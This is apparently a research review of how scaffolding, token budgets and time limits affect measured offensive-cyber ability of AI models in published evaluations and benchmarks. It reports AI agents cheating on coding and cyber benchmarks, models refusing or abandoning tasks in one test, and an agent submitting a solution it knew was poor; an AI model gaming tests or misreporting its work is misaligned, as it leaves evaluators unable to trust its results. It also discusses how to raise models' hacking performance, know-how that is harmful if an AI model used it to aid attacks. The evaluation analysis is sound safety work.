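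The plain agents did surprisingly well at repairs. Claude Code alone repaired 33 flaws for about $120 in model costs. Another 20 of its repairs passed the automatic checks, but reviewers rejected them as wrong. The seven systems together repaired only seven more than the two plain agents, and they missed nine that the plain agents repaired. Zhang and colleagues blame most of these misses on engineering problems, such as time limits too short for large programs, and on failures to find the flaw. They estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

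These results don't measure an elicitation gap. Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, other teams chose other models, and nobody ran a plain agent with any of those models to find the flaws. The repair comparison includes a plain agent, but that agent used an older model and was given an input that the systems had to find for themselves. The final shows that language models added a good deal to conventional tools, at least when several expert teams had built the systems.

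### Finds in real software

Outsiders could check the results of two other well-known systems. Google's Big Sleep, the successor to Project Naptime, found a previously unknown memory error in the database engine SQLite in 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. XBOW, a commercial hacking agent, topped the US leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne in 2025. The companies that received XBOW's reports decided whether the flaws were real, although XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them.

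The flaws that Big Sleep and XBOW found prove that the complete systems work on real targets, but they don't provide an estimate of the gap. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contained, so the finds can't be turned into a success rate. They also don't show what the same models would have found in the same code with a plain scaffold.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a live test of several scaffolds, including ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs up to eight agents at once. Other scaffolds with the same instructions lost track of the wider goal and reported mostly flaws that a standard scanner would detect, while ARTEMIS found and exploited more difficult flaws. The researchers attribute the differences between the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS and two of the other set-ups to scaffolding, and the difference between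 that version and an ARTEMIS version built on other models to the strength of the models.

### Several scaffolds working together

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, alias2-mini, with five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The team then ran four of the scaffolds on each task at the same time, first separately and then with a shared file of notes. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which developed the model and the scaffolds CAI and GCAI, and so has an interest in showing that such systems help.

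| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Four scaffolds, no shared notes | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four scaffolds, shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold is a combination. They emphasise that the version with shared notes solved 19 tasks, 27% more than the 15 Claude Code solved, at a similar cost. But Codex also solved 15, for less than a third of the cost, so the combination spent about $940 more than Codex for each of the four additional tasks.

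Four scaffolds also make at least four attempts at every task. In earlier work by Alias, the same model solved 16 tasks with three attempts at each, under different limits. That is only one fewer than the four scaffolds solved without sharing notes, so most of their advantage over a single scaffold could come from repeated attempts.

The benefit of sharing notes is doubtful too. The paper lists five tasks that the team solved with shared notes but not without them, and the CAI scaffold solved three of the five. CAI never read or wrote a note, so its three successes must have come from luck or some other difference between the runs. (The lists also don't add up, since five tasks gained and one lost would raise the total from 17 to 21, not 19.) The team ran each set-up only once and acknowledges that a scaffold might have solved some of the tasks it missed if it had been run again.

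A more serious discrepancy is that the four scaffolds solved 29 tasks for $3,312 according to an appendix, but 17 tasks for $8,841 according to the main text. The task-by-task record supports 17. Its caption mentions a fix to the anti-cheating measures, so the appendix figures may predate that fix.

The results for single scaffolds are better evidence of headroom than the result for the combination. If Alias had tested its model only with CAI, it would have published a score of 21%. The same model scored 45% with Codex, so the elicitation gap would have been at least 24 points for anyone able to install a free program and pay for the extra tokens. Part of that gap comes from budget, because CAI stops after 100 turns or $10 per run.

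### One model on 41 browser flaws

*ExploitBench* offers a clearer comparison. It asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the patch for each flaw and has up to 300 turns. Automatic checks record whether it reaches the faulty code, triggers the flaw, gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (a protected area meant to contain attacks), escapes the sandbox, and then runs code of its own choosing.

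The researchers ran GPT-5.5 with the minimal scaffold, with automatic reminders and with Codex. Each had three runs per flaw, and a stage counts if any run reached it:

| GPT-5.5 with | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Got out of the sandbox | Ran its own code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Reminders | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
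| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

With Codex, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, up from 13 with the minimal scaffold. That is a rise of 17 percentage points, at a fifth of the cost. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. With the minimal scaffold, the model reached this stage in 31 of 39 runs on the 13 flaws, so it was fairly consistent about which flaws it could handle. A tester who had used only that scaffold would have underestimated the model.

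At the final stage, the scaffold made little difference. With Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, and with the minimal scaffold it had already come within one step of doing so on the same flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Anthropic, gives a count of two, taken from the benchmark's scoreboard. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released publicly, reached the final stage on 18 flaws with the minimal scaffold. The apparent size of the elicitation gap therefore depends on which stage testers score. It was 17 points for control inside the sandbox and 2 points for a complete attack.

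Reminders also helped some models and hurt others. With reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 8 flaws, down from 16 without them, partly because far more of its runs ended in connection failures. Mythos Preview's complete attacks fell from 18 to 16. Across both set-ups, it succeeded on 21 flaws, but with six attempts at each instead of three.

### More time on real vulnerabilities

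*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. An agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Mythos Preview with Claude Code solved 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 with Codex solved 120. Each model ran with only one scaffold, usually its developer's own, so we can't tell from these scores how much either scaffold contributed.

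Both models solved more tasks when given more time. In separate runs of up to six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 successes after two hours to 16 at the end, while Mythos Preview went from 127 to 204 and was still improving. The size of Mythos Preview's gain is uncertain because it had solved 157 tasks in the earlier test with a two-hour limit. The extra four hours therefore added 47 to 77 tasks, or 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on which two-hour result is used as the baseline. Wang and colleagues do not report what Mythos Preview cost.

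More headroom may remain, because Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt, one set of instructions and no specialised exploitation tools. They acknowledge that changing any of these might raise the scores. Across all their runs, including the six-hour ones, the agents solved a combined total of 239 tasks. However, the team switched off standard defences for the main test. When they switched the defences on and retried the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45.

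### Which cases pass

The systems with the most engineering turn out to provide the weakest evidence about any particular model:

| Case | Same model | Same tasks | Known cost | Tools ruled out as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, finding flaws | No plain agent | No | Yes | Partly, by the fuzzer's score |
| AI Cyber Challenge, repairs | No | Same flaws, easier start for the plain agents | Yes | No |
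| Alias, single scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, same basic toolkit |
| Alias, shared notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, but not repetition |
| *ExploitBench*, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, same tools on the target |
| *ExploitGym*, six hours | Yes | Yes | Not for Mythos Preview | Yes, same scaffold |

*ExploitBench* meets the conditions best. Alias's comparison of single scaffolds also meets them, though it ran each task only once and gave the scaffolds unequal budgets. *ExploitGym* provides good evidence that a short time limit creates a gap, but doesn't show what closing it would cost. The AI Cyber Challenge fails as a measure of the gap, although it tested the largest systems under the strictest rules. None of these teams ran a complete system without its language model.

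### Whether the tools or the model deserve the credit

A sceptic can argue, with considerable evidence, that a cyber reasoning system succeeds because of its fuzzers and the experts who built it. Fuzzing alone could have found more than half of the planted flaws in DARPA's final. Language models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending, and the teams had two years to prepare. On this view, such a system reveals little about what the model can do, so it would be unfair to say that a plain test underestimates the model.

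Attackers can use the same tools and hire the same sort of people. Good fuzzers are free, and DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. An attacker can download one without repeating the two years of engineering. An attack also does a company the same harm even if a fuzzer did half the work.

These arguments apply to different questions. A defender who wants to know how many flaws an attacker could find needs *S*<sub>full</sub>, which counts flaws regardless of which component found them. In DARPA's final, it was 54 of 63. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model adds for people who already have fuzzers, so the relevant figure is the 22 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't find. Someone checking a published score needs *S*<sub>full</sub> − *S*<sub>plain</sub>, which the final doesn't provide.

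The two parts of the sceptic's argument should also be treated differently. The work of engineers counts as elicitation if the actor could hire them, but flaws that a fuzzer would find anyway don't count, because the attacker doesn't need the model to find them.

How much a model adds also depends on who uses it. A state probably has excellent fuzzers already, so the model may help it find fewer additional flaws than it would for a criminal group without fuzzers. An amateur may gain little from either. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists' systems are hard for individuals to use because they ran on large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per project. Which version of the model an actor can access may matter even more than tools. GPT-5.5 achieved its 120 successes in *ExploitGym* without OpenAI's usual safety filters, in a version the company provides for approved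 security research. With the filters on and the ordinary prompt, every attempt failed. An ordinary customer using the model that way would therefore have fallen short of the published score, even with the same scaffold and budget.

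## The argument that published assessments systematically underestimate

Project Zero and Palisade each showed that particular published scores were far too low. Some observers draw a broader lesson, that published cyber assessments underestimate AI models as a rule. Their argument has three premises:

- Testers put less effort into elicitation than a capable attacker would.
- Extra effort raises scores substantially.
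- Errors that make scores too high are smaller.

Let *T* be the score that a capable attacker would get with the same model on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The published score then misses *T* by

$$T-S_{\text{pub}}=U-O$$

where *U* is the number of points the testers missed through weak elicitation. *O* is the number the model gained in ways that wouldn't help against a new target, such as remembering a published solution. For scores to be too low as a rule, *U* has to be larger than *O* in most assessments, and not only in the few that someone has re-tested.

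### Who holds the view

Stein-Perlman (2025) makes this argument most strongly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He writes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because they elicit too little, and that they share too little information for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is. He makes this point in passing, and his main complaint is that the companies don't explain why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. In a comment under the post, he also wonders whether such tests matter much.

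*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a developer's result is a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed it. It recommends that developers publish results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. The claim is about what a test can prove, and it would hold even if the gap between published and achievable results were typically tiny.

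The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious still. It says that cyber tests can understate the risk, and that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal more ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. It does not claim that most assessments fall short in this way.

### How hard the testers tried

Three developers' assessments from successive years show how much effort testers have put in. Meta tested Llama 3 in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemini model for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's first open-weight model.

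| | Meta, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Reflection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Beam |
| Test | Simulated ransomware attack on a Windows server | 50 private challenges | 50 private challenges |
| Effort | 85 runs, no advanced prompting | 30 shell commands per challenge, default settings | 1,000 shell commands per challenge, general-purpose scaffold |
| Result | No successful exploit | 11 solved | 9 of 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones solved, but not the one expert challenge |
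| Conclusion | Low risk | No "breakthrough capabilities" for attackers | "Limited" risk |

Meta left several methods untried, including fine-tuning, agent frameworks, a searchable library of documents and four well-known ways of prompting. Anyone could download Llama 3 and try all of them.

Google's limit of 30 commands was very tight for challenges that require several steps. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model often got a command's syntax wrong or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Each mistake used up one of the 30. But the team used two scaffolds, its own and one from Pattern Labs, which supplied the challenges. Using both guards against a serious fault in either one.

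Pattern Labs, which later renamed itself Irregular, also supplied Reflection's challenges. Reflection's limit of 1,000 commands was 33 times Google's, so a lack of turns probably explains far fewer of Beam's failures. But Reflection had not tuned its scaffold for hacking, and it accepts that a stronger one would probably raise the scores and could do so "materially". Reflection kept the "Limited" rating because success fell so steeply between the medium and the hard challenges. That drop is risky to rely on, because the leading models scored near zero on Irregular's own hard challenges until mid-2025 but about 60% by late autumn, as both models and scaffolds improved.

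Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models Reflection compared, but it failed five of the 14 easy ones, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. A model that does well on hard challenges should not struggle with easy ones. Refusals or a problem with the scaffold could have caused the failures. Under METR's guidelines, testers should fix such problems before drawing conclusions.

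Reflection's conclusion is more reliable than its score, for two reasons. First, the rating depends on whether Beam adds to the danger from other open-weight models, so the comparison still works if a weak scaffold limits all of them about equally. Second, Irregular tested Beam separately and concluded that the model "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat. Beam succeeded 43% to 60% of the time on single tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios. However, Irregular did not repeat Reflection's test with a better scaffold. Neither test, as Reflection describes it, included fine-tuning Beam for hacking, which a serious attacker could do with the published weights.

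### Whether practice has improved

Budgets have grown a great deal. By December 2026, AISI was letting the Astra models use more than 70 million tokens in a run.

It is less clear that testers have become more open about what they did. Meta was already frank about its limits in 2024. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three listed their elicitation conditions poorly, although the study covered chemical and biological tests, not hacking. In academic work on applied uses of AI, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. Reflection states its command limit, but in describing the test it gives neither a token limit nor the number of attempts.

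Some developers promise more than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety policy that commits its developer to using fine-tuning and better prompts and scaffolds, and to scaling up elicitation to match the resources of likely attackers. It scores the policy 75% on this point because the policy doesn't specify what resources the developer assumes attackers have. Such a promise is also useful only if the developer then tests its models that way.

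### What attackers would spend

Computing costs would not stop an attacker from exceeding these budgets. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports AISI's estimates of what one cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs at advertised prices: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. An attacker could make 100 runs against one target for about $8,500 with Opus or $119 with DeepSeek's model, but a tester making 100 such runs on each of 71 tasks would pay about $600,000 with Opus.

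Some attackers put work into elicitation. Irregular describes the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, in which attackers built their own software to direct a leading model through much of the work. People still chose the targets and checked the output, which sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Tests of autonomous agents usually exclude this kind of human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that these tests can therefore understate the risk when an agent gets stuck on something a person could easily handle.

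So the first premise is probably true of capable attackers, but it is often false of amateurs, who may get less out of a model than the testers did. It was clearly true of the older assessments, but three examples are too few to show how many assessments it fits.

### Whether large gains are typical

The largest gains came from replacing very basic scaffolds, as in the re-tests by Project Zero and Palisade. Later comparisons that held the model fixed found smaller gains. Alias gained 24 points by switching scaffolds, and GPT-5.5 gained 17 points on one stage of *ExploitBench* but only 2 points on the last stage. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking produced a gain within the margin of error.

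How much a score rises depends on what was lowering it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes more than half of failed tasks in many tests of agents to errors in using tools. It also describes an AISI cyber test that underestimated models because of refusals. Some models ended the test abruptly, and others stopped working on the task.

If such errors caused half of the Gemini model's 39 failures on Google's challenges, fixing them could have raised its score from 11 to at most about 30. The real gain would probably have been much smaller, because an agent that gets past one obstacle often fails at the next, as Wei and colleagues' agent did when it had more turns.

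Gains from larger token budgets vary, though people sometimes quote the largest as if it were normal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites gains of "up to 59 percent" on cyber ranges when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. But McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models they re-analysed on "The Last Ones" had levelled off. The policy conclusion in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* doesn't depend on the typical gain. A model that fails all ten runs with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so a danger threshold is incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

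The same source cites a published result that soon changed. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire cyber range in three of ten runs, and a later evaluation found six of ten. With only ten runs in each set, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not strong evidence of a large elicitation gap.

A weak set-up does not prove that a conclusion was wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", because a better model might fail the same test. Better elicitation might not change the result either, so nobody can say how far Meta's result was from what Llama 3 could do until someone re-runs the test with better prompts.

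### Why large gaps get published

A team that raises another group's score from 20% to 80% can publish the result, but one that works for a month and gets from 20% to 22% may not bother to write it up. If so, published gaps will be larger on average than gaps overall.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone re-tests a large number of assessments, and that the true gaps and the chances of publication are as follows:

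| True gap | Share of assessments | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50% | 10% |
| 10 points | 30% | 50% |
| 40 points | 20% | 90% |

The average true gap is 12 points. The average that readers see weights each gap *g* by its share *w* and its chance of publication π:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i}=\frac{0.1+1.5+7.2}{0.05+0.15+0.18}\approx 23\text{ points}$$

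Readers would think that the typical gap was nearly twice as large as it is, even though every published result was correct.

The choice of what to re-test adds to the problem. Researchers naturally pick an assessment with an obvious weakness, as Project Zero did when it noticed that Meta's prompt left the model no room to reason, over one that already used a good scaffold and a large budget.

Secrecy works in the opposite direction, because criminals, states and start-ups that find large gaps may keep quiet about them.

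Null results exist, but most appear in studies with a different main finding. Lee and colleagues found that D-CIPHER did worse than the older EnIGMA scaffold with all three models they tested. Palisade's most elaborate prompting method did no better than a simpler one. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.6 had only one more success when given four more hours per task. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the main exception, since its main finding was the small gain. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and a small gain supported that decision, so null results may also be subject to selection.

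A better estimate would come from drawing published assessments at random, spending the same number of hours improving each one, and publishing every result. Until someone does that, the known gaps show that assessments can underestimate what models can achieve, but not how often they do.

### What pushes scores up

The simplest reason a score can be too high is that the training data contained the answers. Irregular reports that the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, in a chart where some older models' results are adjusted downwards because of contamination. Cybench's tasks are public, so memorisation may account for some of that rise. Google and Reflection used private challenges, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their results.

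Agents also cheat. CAISI built a tool to search the records of its past tests and found several cases where models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that successful cheating can show real ability, but not the ability the test was meant to measure. For instance, an agent that finds a solution online may be good at searching without being able to break into anything.

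These upward errors can be as large as the gains from elicitation. In Lee and colleagues' tests, web search raised D-CIPHER's average score by 11.5 points, partly through cheating. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have attributed the whole rise to better elicitation. The premise that upward errors are smaller is therefore plausible for private tasks when someone has read the logs, but doubtful for old public tasks when the agent can search the web.

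Hints, a lack of defenders and unlimited attempts also raise scores, but the scores still correctly measure the tasks tested. A model that exploits a flaw after the tester has supplied an input that triggers it has completed that task. A reader would be wrong to assume that the model would do as well against a real company, where nobody supplies the input, security staff may notice the attack, and the attacker may get locked out after one failure.

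In *ExploitGym*, switching on the standard defences cut Mythos Preview's score by 12.5 percentage points, while the longer time limit added only 5 to 9. So if a reader wants to know how the model would do against defended software, testing without defences would mislead them more than the short time limit would.

### Measuring ability and predicting harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that to estimate risk, an assessor has to identify a way of misusing the model, then estimate how often attackers would use it and how much damage it would do. A test score helps identify the misuse but gives only part of what is needed to estimate how often attackers would use it. That also depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them attack more targets, needs little skill and gets past existing defences.

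Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think that writing the message was probably not what limited the criminals. (Their figures are old, and they acknowledge that adoption may simply be slow.)

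They also point out that attackers might use many scaffolds other than the benchmark's, and may build better ones. A score can therefore underestimate a model's ability and still overpredict harm. Testers may be underestimating models even if few attacks have happened, and a large elicitation gap doesn't prove that attacks will follow.

### What the premises support

People who say that assessments underestimate AI models may mean that some scores were far too low, that most are somewhat too low, or that all are too low by a predictable amount.

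The re-tests by Project Zero and Palisade show that some published assessments were far too low. A few clear cases are enough to show this, even though large gaps are more likely to be published.

Most scores are probably somewhat too low as estimates of what a capable attacker could achieve with the model, but this is not proven. Such an attacker can start from the testers' set-up and improve it, so weak elicitation can only make the score too low. Only luck, remembered answers or cheating can make the score overstate the model's ability. If the tasks are private and the testers have checked the logs, it is reasonable to assume that the score is at least a little low. With public tasks and web access, the score could be too high or too low.

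The premises don't show that the size of the error is predictable. "Systematic" can mean that errors usually go in the same direction or that they are usually about the same size, and a reader could correct a score by adding a fixed number of points only in the second case. On the same buffer overflow tests, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 80. Reflection is probably right that a stronger scaffold would raise Beam's score, but the argument doesn't show whether Beam would then solve two more challenges or fifteen.

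## Whether cheap scaffolding gains shrink as models improve

The largest published gains from better scaffolds date from 2024, when models often mangled commands and lost track of long tasks. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so some researchers expect a better scaffold to add less with each generation, until low-effort improvements stop being worthwhile. If they are right, a score from a plain scaffold comes closer to achievable performance as models improve, and Project Naptime's results are a poor guide to current assessments.

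### What newer models no longer need

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why scaffolding gains shrink. Parts of older hacking scaffolds made up for specific weaknesses in the models. A module that summarised the run helped models with short memories, dividing the work between several agents helped models that couldn't follow long instructions, and a searchable library of manuals helped models that didn't know the tools. Newer models have larger memories, follow instructions better and know more of the tools, so these parts add less.

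Deng and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain useful, however, because an agent attacking a network still has to judge whether a route is worth pursuing and when to give it up. Of 200 failed runs, they attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or lost information. They argue that better models alone won't remove the planning failures, so a scaffold that helps with planning should remain valuable.

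In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) observe that researchers have gradually replaced complex hacking scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. They ask whether specialised scaffolds are only "a transient artifact of insufficient models". The core of their scaffold has 630 lines of code, while three rivals have 3 to 15 times as many. They ran it five times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on GOAD, a simulated Windows company network with three domains (separately administered parts). Every run took over at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model took over all three.

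But Happe and Cito did not run a more complex scaffold with those models, so it is unclear what one would have added. An even simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, got into the network in trial runs but no further. Happe and Cito also point out that scaffolds still help smaller models, which matters if attackers run open-weight models on their own computers.

Very weak models don't fit the plateau view either. Naptime did little to improve the performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was probably too weak to operate the tools. A scaffold may help more as models become able to use it, then less once they can do the task without it.

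### METR's comparison on software tasks

In February 2026 METR compared its own general scaffolds with two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and sceptics had suggested that products built for software engineering would do much better than its scaffolds.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep to-do lists.

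METR tested whether the differences could be due to chance by using bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences.

The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, and the curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and in the preliminary result the time horizon barely changed.

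Judging by the run records, some habits suited to working with people seem to have hurt the models when they worked alone. GPT-5 with Codex often ended with a report offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code recognized that its solution was poor only at the last step of its plan, then submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, could moderately improve the results. It also acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex might use the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does. It doubts that this would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a considerable elicitation gap.

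METR's result is good evidence that switching between competent scaffolds adds little on its software tasks. It is weaker evidence that the gains have shrunk, because the gain from this switch seems to have been small all along. METR had earlier tried Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and with Opus 4, and saw no major improvement in either case.

### Off-the-shelf agents in hacking tests

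In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with chatbots based on leading models of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an ordinary scaffold, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

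This re-test changed the model and the method together. To separate their effects, RAND would also have had to run Claude Code with a model from August 2025 and give people Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every run had a clean start. And because the agents solved every challenge, a better scaffold could not have scored higher. The result shows that a novice who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, but the move from chatbot to agent may account for much of the improvement.

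Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, kept the model the same, or nearly so. They ran Codex with its default instructions on 104 web hacking challenges published by XBOW, and compared it with the published scores of two specialised hacking scaffolds, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2:

| Model | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Specialised scaffold | Difference in points |
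|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | No comparison | |

The two rows concern different scaffolds, so the falling difference may not indicate a plateau. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either scaffold, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges before using them. When a challenge counted as solved if either of two passes succeeded, plain Codex also overtook both specialised scaffolds, reaching 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2.

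Adding security advice to the prompt made plain Codex solve fewer challenges. With GPT-5, it solved 70 in each of two passes with its default instructions, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with another. This fits the view that newer models don't need basic guidance. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking systems, likewise reports that general coding agents with simple prompts are remarkably competitive.

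Even so, the choice of a general coding agent mattered. Dhakal and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in OpenCode and Pi, two similar products. Their average solve rates were 14 and 17 percentage points lower than Codex's, partly because they stopped earlier. Codex is cheap for testers only because OpenAI has already paid to develop it.

### The same scaffolds with weaker and stronger models

The direct test of the plateau view runs the same scaffolds with an older and a newer model on the same hacking tasks. Deng and colleagues did this on XBOW's challenges, first with five existing scaffolds and later with four of them, newer models and their own PentestGPT V2. The table shows OpenAI's models, with the last column using GPT-5.2's extended reasoning:

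| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 53% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 50% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 61% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 56% |
| Cochise (earlier version) | 34% | 43% | Not tested |
| Best minus worst of these | 12 points | 9 points | 11 points |
| PentestGPT V2 | Not tested | Not tested | 85% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the differences between scaffolds shrink by more than half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The best scaffold scored 44% more than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% more with GPT-5, so its relative lead fell by just under half. But a relative lead shrinks whenever all the scores rise by the same number of points. The gap in points fell only from 12 to 9, and the odds ratio between best and worst fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

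Some of that fall may be real, because the range was also 9 points with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. However, only one older model shows the wider range, and scores in the later test varied by 2 to 3 points between trials. The differences also did not keep shrinking, since the range with GPT-5.2 was 11 points and the odds ratio was about 1.6.

Deng and colleagues report that the range fell from two machines to one on a second set of tasks, 13 complete machines to break into. That comparison leaves out Cochise, a scaffold specialised for Windows networks, which they had included on XBOW. Cochise took over four machines whichever model it used, while the best scaffold went from six to eight. With Cochise included, the range doubled from two machines to four.

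PentestGPT V2 also gives some reason to doubt the plateau view. It beat the best older scaffold by 24 to 31 points on XBOW across three newer models, with and without extended reasoning. The older scaffolds may have converged because they all compensated for the same weaknesses, which are disappearing as models improve. If so, their convergence is weak evidence about how much a new design can add.

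Most of that advantage disappears in a comparison with plain Codex. GPT-5.2 scores 50% with AutoPT, 80% with Codex and 85% with PentestGPT V2, though the laboratories used different settings and budgets, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A poor scaffold still hides much of a strong model's ability, but the differences between good scaffolds are small.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, provide a harder test. An agent receives the source code of a real program and has to write an input that makes the program follow a particular path. In one version it can check how close its input came, and in the other it gets no feedback. The best agent reached only 55%, so none was near the ceiling. They ran five models with both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a simpler general scaffold. Two of the models are successive releases from the same company:

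| Model | Feedback, Terminus 2 | Feedback, Claude Code | No feedback, Terminus 2 | No feedback, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 41.7% | 6.9% | 26.7% |

With feedback, using Claude Code instead of Terminus 2 adds about 22 points for GLM-5.1 and 32 for the stronger model, but the odds ratio falls from 18 to 6. The odds ratio of 18 is very uncertain because GLM-5.1 succeeded only once with Terminus 2, and a second success would have halved it. Without feedback, the gain rises from zero to 20 points, and the odds ratio from 1 to about 5. In that setting, as with Naptime, the weaker model could hardly do the tasks with either scaffold.

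Claude Code's advantage with feedback was between 14 and 32 points for all five models. Some of this may reflect faults in how a model and a scaffold worked together. Qwen3.7-Max scored 30% with Claude Code and 0% with Terminus 2, a result that testers following METR's guidelines would investigate before drawing conclusions. Terminus 2 sometimes scored poorly despite making many tool calls. With Kimi-K2.6, it made a median of about 243 tool calls per run and scored 3.7%, while the model developer's own scaffold made 68 and scored 16.7%. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once, and caution that some set-ups have fewer than 60 valid runs.

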